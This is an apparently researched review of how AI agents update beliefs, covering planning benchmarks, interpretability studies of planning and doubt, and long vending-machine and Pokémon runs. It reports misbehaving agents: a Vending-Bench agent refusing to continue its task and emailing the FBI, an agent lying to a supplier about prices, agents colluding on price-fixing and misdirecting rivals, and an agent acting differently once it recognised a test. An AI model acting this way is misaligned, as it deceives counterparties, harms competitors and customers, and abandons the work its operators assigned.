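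The result comes from a single 2024 model, so it is weak evidence about current agents. The model's stated probabilities may also differ from the beliefs that guide its play. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* found that Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss encoded substantially more accurate beliefs about hidden parts of a game than they reported in words. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach beyond poker to evaluate how beliefs change over many turns as evidence accumulates.

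### Plans that run into hidden constraints

An agent can revise its beliefs correctly and still fail to find a new plan. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 307 household tasks. If the task is to remove wrinkles from a suit, the agent might propose an iron and learn that there isn't one in the house. It may then propose another hot appliance and learn that the user is worried about tools that produce high heat.

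At the standard difficulty, each task has on average about 20 constraints on what is available and 22 on what the user wants. The agent learns of a constraint only when it proposes a plan that breaks it. The test ends when a plan breaks no constraints, the turns run out, or the agent breaks only constraints it already knows about for two turns in a row. For the final plan to count as a success, language-model judges must also give it at least 4 out of 5 on each of four criteria: its tools are available, it is physically plausible, it would achieve the goal, and it is safe.

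| Model | Final plan satisfied every constraint | Final plan also passed the quality test | Repeated violations per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 89.6% | 67.8% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.3% | 61.9% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.2% | 43.3% | 0.46 |
| GPT-5-nano | 67.8% | 42.4% | 1.33 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 77.0% | 35.5% | 1.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.2% | 34.5% | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.7% | 29.3% | 0.65 |
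| Qwen3-32B | 80.1% | 17.9% | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.6% | 17.3% | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.4% | 14.4% | 0.86 |

GPT-5's best score was 67.75%. About two thirds of its failures were plans that respected every constraint but fell short on quality, so not all of them were failures to revise its beliefs. Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied the constraints slightly more often than GPT-5 but scored about half as much overall. The overall score therefore depends heavily on whether a model can think of another workable method once the obvious ones are unavailable.

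Repeated violations of a constraint are a better measure of clinging to an old belief, since the agent has already learned about it. They were fairly rare in the best models, and some may come from forgetting instead. To test this, the researchers added a list of all the constraints revealed so far to every prompt. Forgetting explained only part of the problem: the share of plans that satisfied every constraint typically rose by 5% to 15%, but the overall success rate rose by less than 3% for three of the four models tested.

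In another experiment, the agent learned which quality its plan lacked and could revise the plan up to six times. The success rate rose by about 10%, but the share of plans that satisfied every constraint fell by roughly 20% for the two proprietary models and 40% for the two open ones. The models often fixed one fault but broke a constraint they had previously satisfied. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models give too much weight to the latest feedback, which would be a form of yielding.

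User preferences caused more trouble than missing tools, possibly because one preference can rule out many methods. In both cases, the feedback stated the broken constraint directly, so the agents had to revise their beliefs and plans but did not have to notice the problem themselves.

### Tools that stop working without warning

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people learn a rule for sorting cards and the examiner then changes it without telling them. In the main version, an agent arranges meetings using three groups of interchangeable tools. Only one group works at a time, and calls to the others return a failure message with no explanation.

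Each run lasts 90 turns, and the working group can change after turns 15, 40 and 65. At the second and third of these points, the run splits into three branches. The working group stays the same in one branch, while in the others it changes to one of the other two groups. Ye ran the test 16 times with each of four models. The results for turns 41 to 65 show the share of turns in which the agent completed its task:

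| Model | No change | Return to a group that worked before | Change to a group that had never worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

In the branch without a change, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed only 80% of turns, so most of its failures after a return to an earlier group may have had nothing to do with the change. Its completion rate fell to 39% with an unfamiliar group, which is much stronger evidence that it failed to adapt. In 57% of those turns, it called no working tool, even though the failures were visible in its context.

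DeepSeek-v4-pro tended to commit to whichever group of tools it chose early in a run. If that group was the one that worked later, it did well. Otherwise, it often kept calling tools that failed. GPT-5.5 instead called the working group along with one or both of the others. Only about half of its calls went to the working group, even in the branch where nothing had changed.

This hedging uses extra calls but protects the agent when a tool fails. It greatly lowers Ye's main score, which multiplies the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. After a return to an earlier group, GPT-5.5 scored 0.27 and DeepSeek 0.41, although GPT-5.5 completed every turn and DeepSeek completed three quarters of them. A low score can therefore mean that an agent is clinging to its old belief or that it is hedging, and only the completion rate and the pattern of calls can distinguish the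 two.

GPT-5.5's hedging also depended on how the tools were described. In a separate test with five groups of cloud-storage tools, it called all five on every turn when the descriptions presented them as complementary, but only about one when they were presented as competing providers. Even GPT-5.5 did worse when the unfamiliar group did not start working until after turn 65, completing 69% of turns. With 16 runs per model, small differences between these percentages are not reliable. A prompt telling agents to switch groups after a failure greatly improved the scores of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek but had little effect on the other two models.

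### When the history no longer matches the world

Agents in Ye's test kept their full history, including every failure message. In practice, a harness may shorten or tidy the history of a long task. Removing old mistakes may reduce self-conditioning, but it can also hide an error that still needs fixing.

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, published in November 2026, tested this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In one experiment, an agent filling in a plan, such as a week of meals, has already saved a wrong entry. The researchers froze 319 such situations, edited the agent's history but not the plan, and had each model continue. They measured how many of the next few unfinished or wrong entries the model got right.

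| History the model received | Entries correct |
| --- | --- |
| Unedited | 50% |
| Unedited, with a note containing no useful information | 51% |
| Unedited, with a note that identified the error and gave the correct value | 66% |
| Rewritten to show that the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

The last two histories both contained the correct value, but the task appeared to be finished in the rewritten one, so the model had less reason to return to it. These models did worse with the rewritten history than with the original, whereas a model that simply copied correct values from its context would have done better. About three quarters of the honest note's benefit came from the entry it identified.

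A second experiment also varied the actual state of the environment. In AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications, the researchers stopped an agent just after it had changed a database. They either undid the change or left it in place, then showed the next model a message reporting either success or failure. The table gives the share of whole tasks that the two models completed, over 1,040 runs.

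| Message in the history | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

The models did better when the message was true. A false report of success could lead them to skip necessary work, and a false report of failure could lead them to repeat work already done. In tasks where the change added a row to a database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message. Six of the eight models tested this way did clearly better with true messages by the study's stricter statistical standard. GPT-4o-mini, one of the oldest, showed no clear effect.

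The experiments don't establish that the truth of the messages alone made the difference. The failure message stated explicitly that no data had changed, while the success messages were less specific, and the helpful note in the meal-planning experiment contained the answer. The researchers also edited single messages instead of testing a real compaction system. But the results are good evidence that recent models often rely on their history when they could check the world, which makes a false summary harmful.

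An agent can overlook such an error even when nobody has falsified its history. The meal-planning situations came from 1,350 earlier runs. The agent declared the task finished in 1,074 of them, and in 393 of those (37%), the plan still contained a wrong value that the tool had confirmed as saved.

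## Evidence from inside the networks

An agent may register that something is wrong without saying so in its written output, and its behaviour often can't reveal this. Researchers therefore also study a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They have found plans inside several networks and shown that changing those plans changes behaviour. They have also found networks that perform well despite having an incoherent model of their world. Some language models represent something like doubt, but there is little evidence that agents use it to decide when to check an assumption.

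### What a capable agent must know

A network trained only to act may have no separate part that predicts the results of its actions. Several theorems show that if such a network is good enough at enough tasks, an observer could still reconstruct a world model from its choices.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent in a world with fixed rules and a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state. It receives goals with up to n parts to complete in order, and its chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

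The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, it may have to visit a bridge 100 times and either find it closed at most k times or find it closed more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of the two. An observer can raise k from zero until the agent switches, and dividing the switching point by 100 gives an estimate of how often the bridge is closed. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a given state, the error of the estimate is at most

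√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Agents that achieve longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model of their world. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent that only pursues immediate results needs no model. They also tested a version of the method on an agent in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The method recovered the world's rules with a low average error, even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

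The guarantee is weakest for rare events. If n is 101, δ is 0.1 and the bridge is closed half the time, the estimate is within 7.5 percentage points of the truth. If the bridge is closed 1% of the time, the estimate is within 1.5 points, so it could still be zero. The bound rules out an estimate of zero only for goals with more than about 220 parts, or about 2,200 if the bridge is closed 0.1% of the time. An agent that assumes the bridge never closes sees no value in checking whether it is closed, so the theorem allows the kind of error that an agent is least likely to look for.

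In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent which makes good decisions after a large set of changes in the world must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a particular treatment. To judge their risks without trial and error, she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment and that the agent is told what has changed. Adapting without being told is harder and requires at least as much knowledge, but the theorem does not explain how an agent would notice the change.

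*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) drops several of these assumptions. Its agents may act randomly and see only part of the world, and they need low regret only on average over a set of tests. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also extends the 2025 theorem in this direction, and shows that less general agents already contain enough information to reconstruct a model.

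In Nayebi's tests, the agent bets on whether a certain observation will follow a certain series of actions. To bet well, it must remember anything that changes the right bet. For example, suppose two drivers reach the same fork and see the same road, but only one has heard that the bridge is closed. An agent that treats their situations alike will bet badly in at least one of them.

An agent can bet well without knowing how likely an outcome is. A driver who is 79% sure that the bridge is open makes the same bet as one who is 99.9% sure, and Nayebi proves that in general even perfect bets of this kind do not reveal the probabilities. The probabilities can be recovered if the agent must also choose between the bet and lotteries with many different known chances of winning. Deciding whether to telephone before a journey is a choice of this sort. So tasks that reward well-judged checks, unlike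 tasks that only reward the most likely guess, put pressure on an agent to represent how unsure it is.

An average also hides errors in unusual situations. If a model of 1,000 transitions has an average error of one percentage point, ten transitions could be completely wrong. An agent that seldom leaves its usual path would lose little from mistakes elsewhere until something forced it off that path. All these theorems concern what an observer could work out from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem does not show that the agent uses the model to plan.

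### Plans that researchers can read and change

Researchers have to look at a network's activations to find out whether it plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Some pushes make the puzzle impossible to finish, so the player has to think ahead. The network learned to play through reinforcement learning and has no built-in world model or search.

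Bush and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it later and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. Both did far better than similar probes given only the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

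The researchers then tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the pattern that the probe had learned for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for moving that way. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random patterns of similar size instead.

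| Layer altered | Agent walks the long way | Same, random patterns | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, random patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The first layer's result for boxes is weak because random patterns also worked fairly often and their success varied widely. The third layer's results are strong evidence that the agent acts on the plan the probes detect.

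The agent also seems to revise its plans. When Bush and colleagues made it wait five steps before moving, the plan in its activations predicted its later actions better. In some hand-picked examples, it first planned an attractive route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. However, the agent can always see the whole board. A new wall appears in its input at once, so it never has to infer one that it cannot see.

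Researchers have found similar evidence in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. They studied the network without the search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes a version with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It handles each of the 64 squares much as a language model handles a token.

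In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) used activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position, then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original one. If the network's preferred move changed a lot, that square's activations had mattered. Activations for the squares where certain future moves would land had an unusually large effect on the choice of the current move. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that are hard to judge without looking ahead, so their results show that the network looks ahead in some positions, but not that it does so in all of them.

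*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies the same tests to "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network seems to find the right move partway through its calculation but ends up choosing another. The paper concludes that the look-ahead works in these cases but the network's learned preferences override it. A network can therefore calculate correctly without acting on the result.

Language models also plan, at least over short distances. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. They broke its activations into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a particular idea. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

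When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases, often changing the rest of the line to fit. In the case they examined most closely, the change worked only at the line break, which suggests that the model had selected the final word there.

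The researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because their method misses some plans. The plan covers only a single line. An agent that works for hours keeps much of its plan in text, and this experiment provides no evidence about how the agent's activations interact with that written plan.

### Good performance with an incoherent model

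A network can perform well on familiar tasks even if its internal model is incoherent. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks nearly always gave legal turns and reached the destination. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by a network's directions, it included streets that do not exist, some of which ran over other streets.

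The experimenters then tested the networks with detours. They randomly replaced a small share of a network's chosen turns with other legal ones, and the network had to find its way from each new position. For a network trained on the shortest routes, replacing 1% of turns reduced the success rate from nearly 100% to about two thirds, whereas a driver with a correct map would only have arrived a little later.

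Such a network's training data seldom include the results of a wrong turn, so errors in its model of the side streets barely affect its performance in training. Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on random routes had more coherent maps and handled detours better. This fits the theorems, since random routes test many more of the city's connections. A long record of success on normal routes is therefore poor evidence of what an agent will do after its plan fails.

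In 2025, Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on orbital mechanics. They trained a transformer on the paths of simulated planets, and it predicted later positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy for a network that had learned Newton's law of gravitation, because that law determines both the path and the force. Instead, its predictions implied a strange formula that changed with the sample of solar systems. The network had apparently learned to continue familiar paths without learning the law behind them. It might still contain some of the law in a form that the extra training did not draw out, but it did not apply what it had learned to a closely related question.

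Both studies show that accurate predictions do not prove that a network has a coherent model. But the networks were trained for one narrow purpose, so their failures do not show that a large language model's knowledge of streets or gravity is equally poor.

A model may also be coherent at first and deteriorate during a task. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) measured this with simulated puzzles in which a program recorded the true state at every step. In the main puzzle, an agent moves objects between rooms and containers. After each action, the language model writes down what it believes the current state is, then reads this description before choosing the next action. The study therefore measures a written world model, not one represented in the activations.

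With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent solved every puzzle at the smallest state size, 5, and none at 20 or above. A finer test found the drop at about 14. Near this point, the written state usually went wrong before the actions did. It was 84% accurate three steps before the first illegal action, 68% two steps before, 51% one step before, and 39% at the action itself. Across three types of puzzle and two models, the written state went wrong first in 71% to 78% of failed runs, and at the same step as the action in most of the rest. It typically went wrong two steps before the action.

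Song and Cai compare the drop to water boiling and argue that it is too sudden to come from a gradual build-up of errors. This explanation is less certain than the order of events. They chose the main puzzle partly because a pilot study had shown a sharp drop in success. They also report that stronger models reach the drop later, but the smaller GPT-4o-mini reached it at about 19, later than GPT-4o at about 16.

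Two steps would give an agent enough time to stop and look again if it knew its description was deteriorating. The experiment detected the errors by comparing the description with the true state, which the agent could not do. A separate model call checked each chosen action for errors, but it could not stop the action, so the experiment cannot show whether acting on such warnings would have helped.

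### Signals of doubt

An agent would have a better chance of stopping in time if its activations indicated that it might be wrong. To look for such a signal, researchers record a model's activations while it answers many questions, then train a probe to predict which answers are wrong. Hadas Orgad and colleagues did this in 2024 and found that the activations contained considerable information about errors, especially at the tokens that state the answer. But a probe trained on one set of questions often did badly on another, so it had probably not found a general sign that an answer might be wrong. In some cases the activations indicated the right answer even though the model repeatedly gave a wrong one.

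*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* found a similar gap between activations and stated beliefs in games. Models can also misdescribe their own thinking in simpler cases. When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it said it had carried the one. Its activations showed instead that one set of features had estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. An agent's claim to be sure is therefore weak evidence about what its activations represent.

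A probe can predict a model's errors without detecting doubt. Models often make mistakes about obscure villages, for example, so a probe that only recognises obscure names will predict many errors. To test for this, researchers can train a second probe on the question alone, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban board, and measure how much better the probe trained on activations predicts errors.

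Even an accurate probe would raise many false alarms over a long task. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, 10 of them wrong, and a probe flags 80% of the wrong steps and 5% of the right ones. It will flag about 8 wrong steps and 50 right ones, so only about one alarm in seven will be real. That error rate might be acceptable if each alarm prompted a quick check, but not if each one stopped the work.

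An agent may also have no doubt to detect about some false assumptions, because it has never considered the alternative. Researchers could train a probe to estimate the probability a model assigns to a particular alternative, but only if they had already thought of that alternative.

Researchers can test whether a signal can affect behaviour by changing it. The Anthropic researchers found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that lead it to say it cannot answer. These features are active by default when the model is asked about a person, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the researchers weakened the "can't answer" features, the model invented a sport for a person it had never heard of. This is good evidence that something like doubt normally keeps the model from guessing. But the signal concerns whether a name is familiar, and an agent's most harmful assumptions may involve files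 and systems it has just read about.

An intervention can also create a situation that never arises naturally. In another Anthropic experiment, researchers had to set the relevant features to about four times their normal strength to make the model produce a synonym instead of an antonym. Similarly, if an agent makes a check only when doubt is several times stronger than normal, it can respond to doubt but usually doesn't.

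To show that an agent uses its internal signal of doubt, researchers would need to follow it through ordinary long tasks. If it does, the signal should be stronger before the agent checks something than before similar steps where it doesn't. Weakening the signal within its normal range should make the agent skip checks, and strengthening it should make the agent check the doubtful assumption rather than become more cautious about everything. Researchers would also need to track what the agent does after a check, because it can detect a problem and carry on anyway, as the models that went in circles on Wikipedia did.

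## Agents observed over long runs in games and simulated businesses

Researchers rarely record an agent's activations over days of work, so most evidence about very long runs comes from the agent's actions and writing. Long runs produce situations that nobody designed as a test. In one Pokémon run, the agent's software entered button presses too slowly, so the agent got stuck on a slope that would not trap a human player. Long runs also give a false belief time to spread into notes, messages and later plans, where researchers can trace it.

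This evidence is weaker on why agents fail and how often. Long runs usually have no control run, and they are expensive, so researchers do few of them. If an agent breaks down in one run out of five on average, five runs will include no breakdown about a third of the time. A final score, such as money in the bank, also mixes many abilities. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of agents that run vending machines, points out that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

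### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders goods by email and sets prices. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, and a program calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the season and the day of the week. A sub-agent acts as an on-site worker, moving goods from storage to the machine and collecting the cash. The main agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can keep notes in three databases. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

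The score is the agent's net worth at the end, which is its cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices. Each model did the task five times, and one person did it once, for five hours.

| | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Fewest units sold in a run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 |
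| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked average daily sales and worked out that it sold more at weekends, a pattern the human participant never discovered. In its worst run, it sold nothing. The gap between these two runs was larger than the gap between the average results of the best and worst models.

### Goods that had not arrived

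Most of the breakdowns began when the agent assumed that goods were in storage on the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email. It told the sub-agent to stock the machine, but the goods sometimes came later in the day, so the sub-agent reported an error. The agent could have solved the problem by waiting for the email that announces a delivery or by checking the inventory again later.

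Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days and went as follows:

1. The agent believes its orders have arrived when they have not, and its attempts to stock the machine fail.
2. It also believes that it will lose the business after ten days without sales. The real rule concerns ten days of unpaid fees.
3. Around message 190, it searches for emergency contacts and writes to an "Executive Team" about a critical system failure.
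4. At message 245, it announces that the business is closing.
5. The $2 fee still leaves its account each day. At message 311 it reports the charges as unauthorised, and at message 359 it writes to the FBI about a cyber financial crime.
6. The harness sends its standard reminder to continue the mission. The agent refuses, later declares the business physically non-existent, and ends the run with an empty message.

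The agent noticed that something was wrong and changed its plan drastically, but it revised the wrong belief. The failed restocking suggested that the goods hadn't arrived yet, but the agent took it as a sign that the system was broken. The daily fee was good evidence that the business was still open, but the agent had already concluded that it was closed, so it interpreted the fee as theft. By its own count, it still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

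Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before an order came, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It wrote to the supplier every day and shortened its deadlines for legal action from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini also mistook goods in transit for goods delivered. Later, for about 1,300 messages, it typed the names of its tools in ordinary text, which the harness could not act on. The harness contributed to this failure by repeating the same general reminder instead of sending an error message that identified the mistake.

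One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, recovered after declaring at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, while writing a story about itself, it reread a delivery email and noticed for the first time that the email was dated after its failed attempt to stock the machine. It then had the sub-agent stock the machine and made some sales.

Running out of memory doesn't explain the breakdowns well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept making sales for an average of 51 days after its 30,000-token memory filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens of history than with 10,000, though with five runs per setting this could be partly chance.

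### Does the failure persist?

Andon Labs, which created the test, has since made the business harder to run in *Vending-Bench 2*, where suppliers may overcharge or close down, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. Each run lasts a simulated year, and the score is the final bank balance. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, which also leads on ARC-AGI-3, had the highest average, at $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives averages over six runs of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5.

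Total breakdowns, such as an agent closing its shop in the third week, seem to have become rare or disappeared among the best models. Andon Labs reports that the leading models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and show no sign of getting worse.

Some of the improvement may come from the new set-up. The agent now has better tools for notes and reminders, and its instructions state that goods appear in the storage inventory automatically when they arrive. But much of the improvement must come from better models, because weaker ones still fail on the new version. Grok 4.3, for example, started with $500 and ended with $35 on average.

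Agents still make smaller errors of the same kind. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs as saying that GPT-5.1 did badly because it trusted its environment and suppliers too much. In one case it paid a supplier before it had an order specification, and the supplier had gone out of business. Andon Labs also says that models misremember prices all the time. The published scores don't show how often recent agents still try to stock goods that haven't arrived, and an agent that corrects this mistake the next morning loses very little money.

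An agent can also be too suspicious. In November 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 described Andon Labs' findings on Claude Fable 5.2 in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*. The agent recognised the benchmark and recalled details from the paper about it. When a supplier closed, it suspected a trap, and it took customers' complaints for test questions. It placed small orders, bargained weakly and ranked twelfth.

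The agent correctly believed it was being tested, but almost any event would have fit that belief, so it was little help in deciding what to do. For example, a closed supplier can't deliver, whether or not someone arranged the closure. The account doesn't establish that the agent's suspicion caused its timid trading, but it weakens the idea that long simulations show how agents behave when they believe the stakes are real.

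Even the best agents may earn far less than is possible. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's average, though nobody has demonstrated this in a published run. If the estimate is right, some of the gap may come from assumptions that never cause an error message, such as an untested belief that customers would not pay more.

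### A real shop

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through Slack. It could keep notes. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and posed as the wholesalers.

The agent running the shop lost money, partly because it acted on things it had made up. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also set prices for metal cubes without researching them and sold the cubes at a loss. When an employee questioned the staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff, the agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

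On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model cannot wear clothes, and Claudius sent many emails to Anthropic's security team.

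The episode ended after Claudius realised that it was April Fools' Day. Its notes described a meeting with the security team that never took place, in which it learned that somebody had modified it to believe it was a person, as a joke. Claudius gave this explanation to the staff and went back to normal work, having dropped one false belief by adopting another. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the confusion or why it ended.

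Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the agent, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could now see what it had paid for each item, check prices in a web browser, keep customer records and set itself reminders. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was a prompt instruction to check the price and delivery time before answering a customer who asked for a new product, so the check didn't depend on the agent recognizing that it was unsure.

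Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, with much less success. The chief executive agent approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, so the second was not an independent check on the first.

People had to step in to correct several of the agents' false beliefs in this phase. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans such deals. In a vote on the chief executive's name, Claudius accepted one employee's unsupported claim about how many colleagues had voted for "Big Dawg". It then confused naming the executive with electing one and announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job. The project's overseers reversed this.

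These results cannot separate the effect of the newer models from that of the tools, because Anthropic changed both over the same months, with no clear boundary between the phases. The customers' behaviour changed too, as employees grew tired of pressing for discounts. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal, who were new to this, had more success against a similar set-up. Futurism reports that their shop started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

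Andon Labs has also let agents start real businesses of their own choosing. Its *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists businesses including Santa Picked Up, which had made four sales and lost $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs, which had made two sales and lost $503. New businesses often lose money at first, so these losses are only weak evidence that success in the simulation doesn't carry over to real businesses.

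### Notes that kept errors alive

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to play Pokémon Blue, a game in which the player crosses a fictional country, trains creatures and wins battles. The agent planned well over long stretches. After losing to one opponent, it spent more than 24 hours training two creatures suited to the rematch, and won.

The harness gave Gemini a picture of the screen and information from the game's memory. Every 100 turns it replaced the record of recent actions with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries again. Gemini also kept a list of goals. Every 25 turns, another copy of Gemini read the same context, criticised the play and tried to point out false statements.

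In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the player must bring him tea instead. The agent several times became convinced that it needed the tea, which does not exist in Pokémon Blue, and spent many hours looking for it.

*Gemini 2.5* uses the term "context poisoning" for false information about the game getting into many parts of the context, such as the summaries and the goals. This information can take a very long time to remove. If a new summary leaves out the tea but the goal list still contains it, the model may write the tea back into the next summary. Each repetition also looks like more evidence, although all of them come from the same mistake.

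The belief about the tea came from the model, which had mixed up two versions of the game in its training data. The harness helped preserve it by making the model work from its own earlier summaries and goals. The critic was a weak safeguard because it was the same model reading the same context, and *Gemini 2.5* reports that the critic caused some of these fixations. The map was less vulnerable because a program filled it in from the game's memory as the agent explored, so the model's misunderstandings could not change which squares it showed.

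The model mattered a great deal. With the same harness, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash made much slower progress than Gemini 2.5 Pro and often failed to find even simple routes. Context mattered too. The main agent had trouble with a maze where the way out seemed close but required a long detour, while a fresh copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a prompt devoted to finding a path, solved it in one attempt.

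For the second full run, the developer told the model to play as if it had never seen the game and to ignore what it knew about events and locations. The agent avoided several of its earlier false beliefs, although the instruction may also have kept it from using correct knowledge. One run is not enough to show how much the instruction helped.

The agent could also abandon a failing approach when its notes didn't support a false goal. When its slow button presses left it stuck on the slope, it tried walking out, using an escape rope and digging. After four hours, it thought of using a creature that could fly it to another town. Ordinary players don't get stuck this way, so the agent could not have learned the solution from a guide to the game.

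### Predicting rivals

Other players add another difficulty, because a belief about a rival can become false when the rival changes its strategy. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. They can email each other, trade and make agreements, but each has its own score.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. A rival that had planned around the agreement then had to detect the lower price, stop relying on the promise and change its own prices.

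Agents in these contests clearly reason about what others believe. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing agreement and deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers. In a solo run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00. Andon Labs found in the run's records that the agent had asked for that discount and been refused. The new supplier matched the invented price. To plan such a lie, an agent has to predict how a false belief will change someone else's behaviour.

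There is much less evidence that agents revise their own predictions about rivals. The September contest consisted of four games:

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance against the other two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

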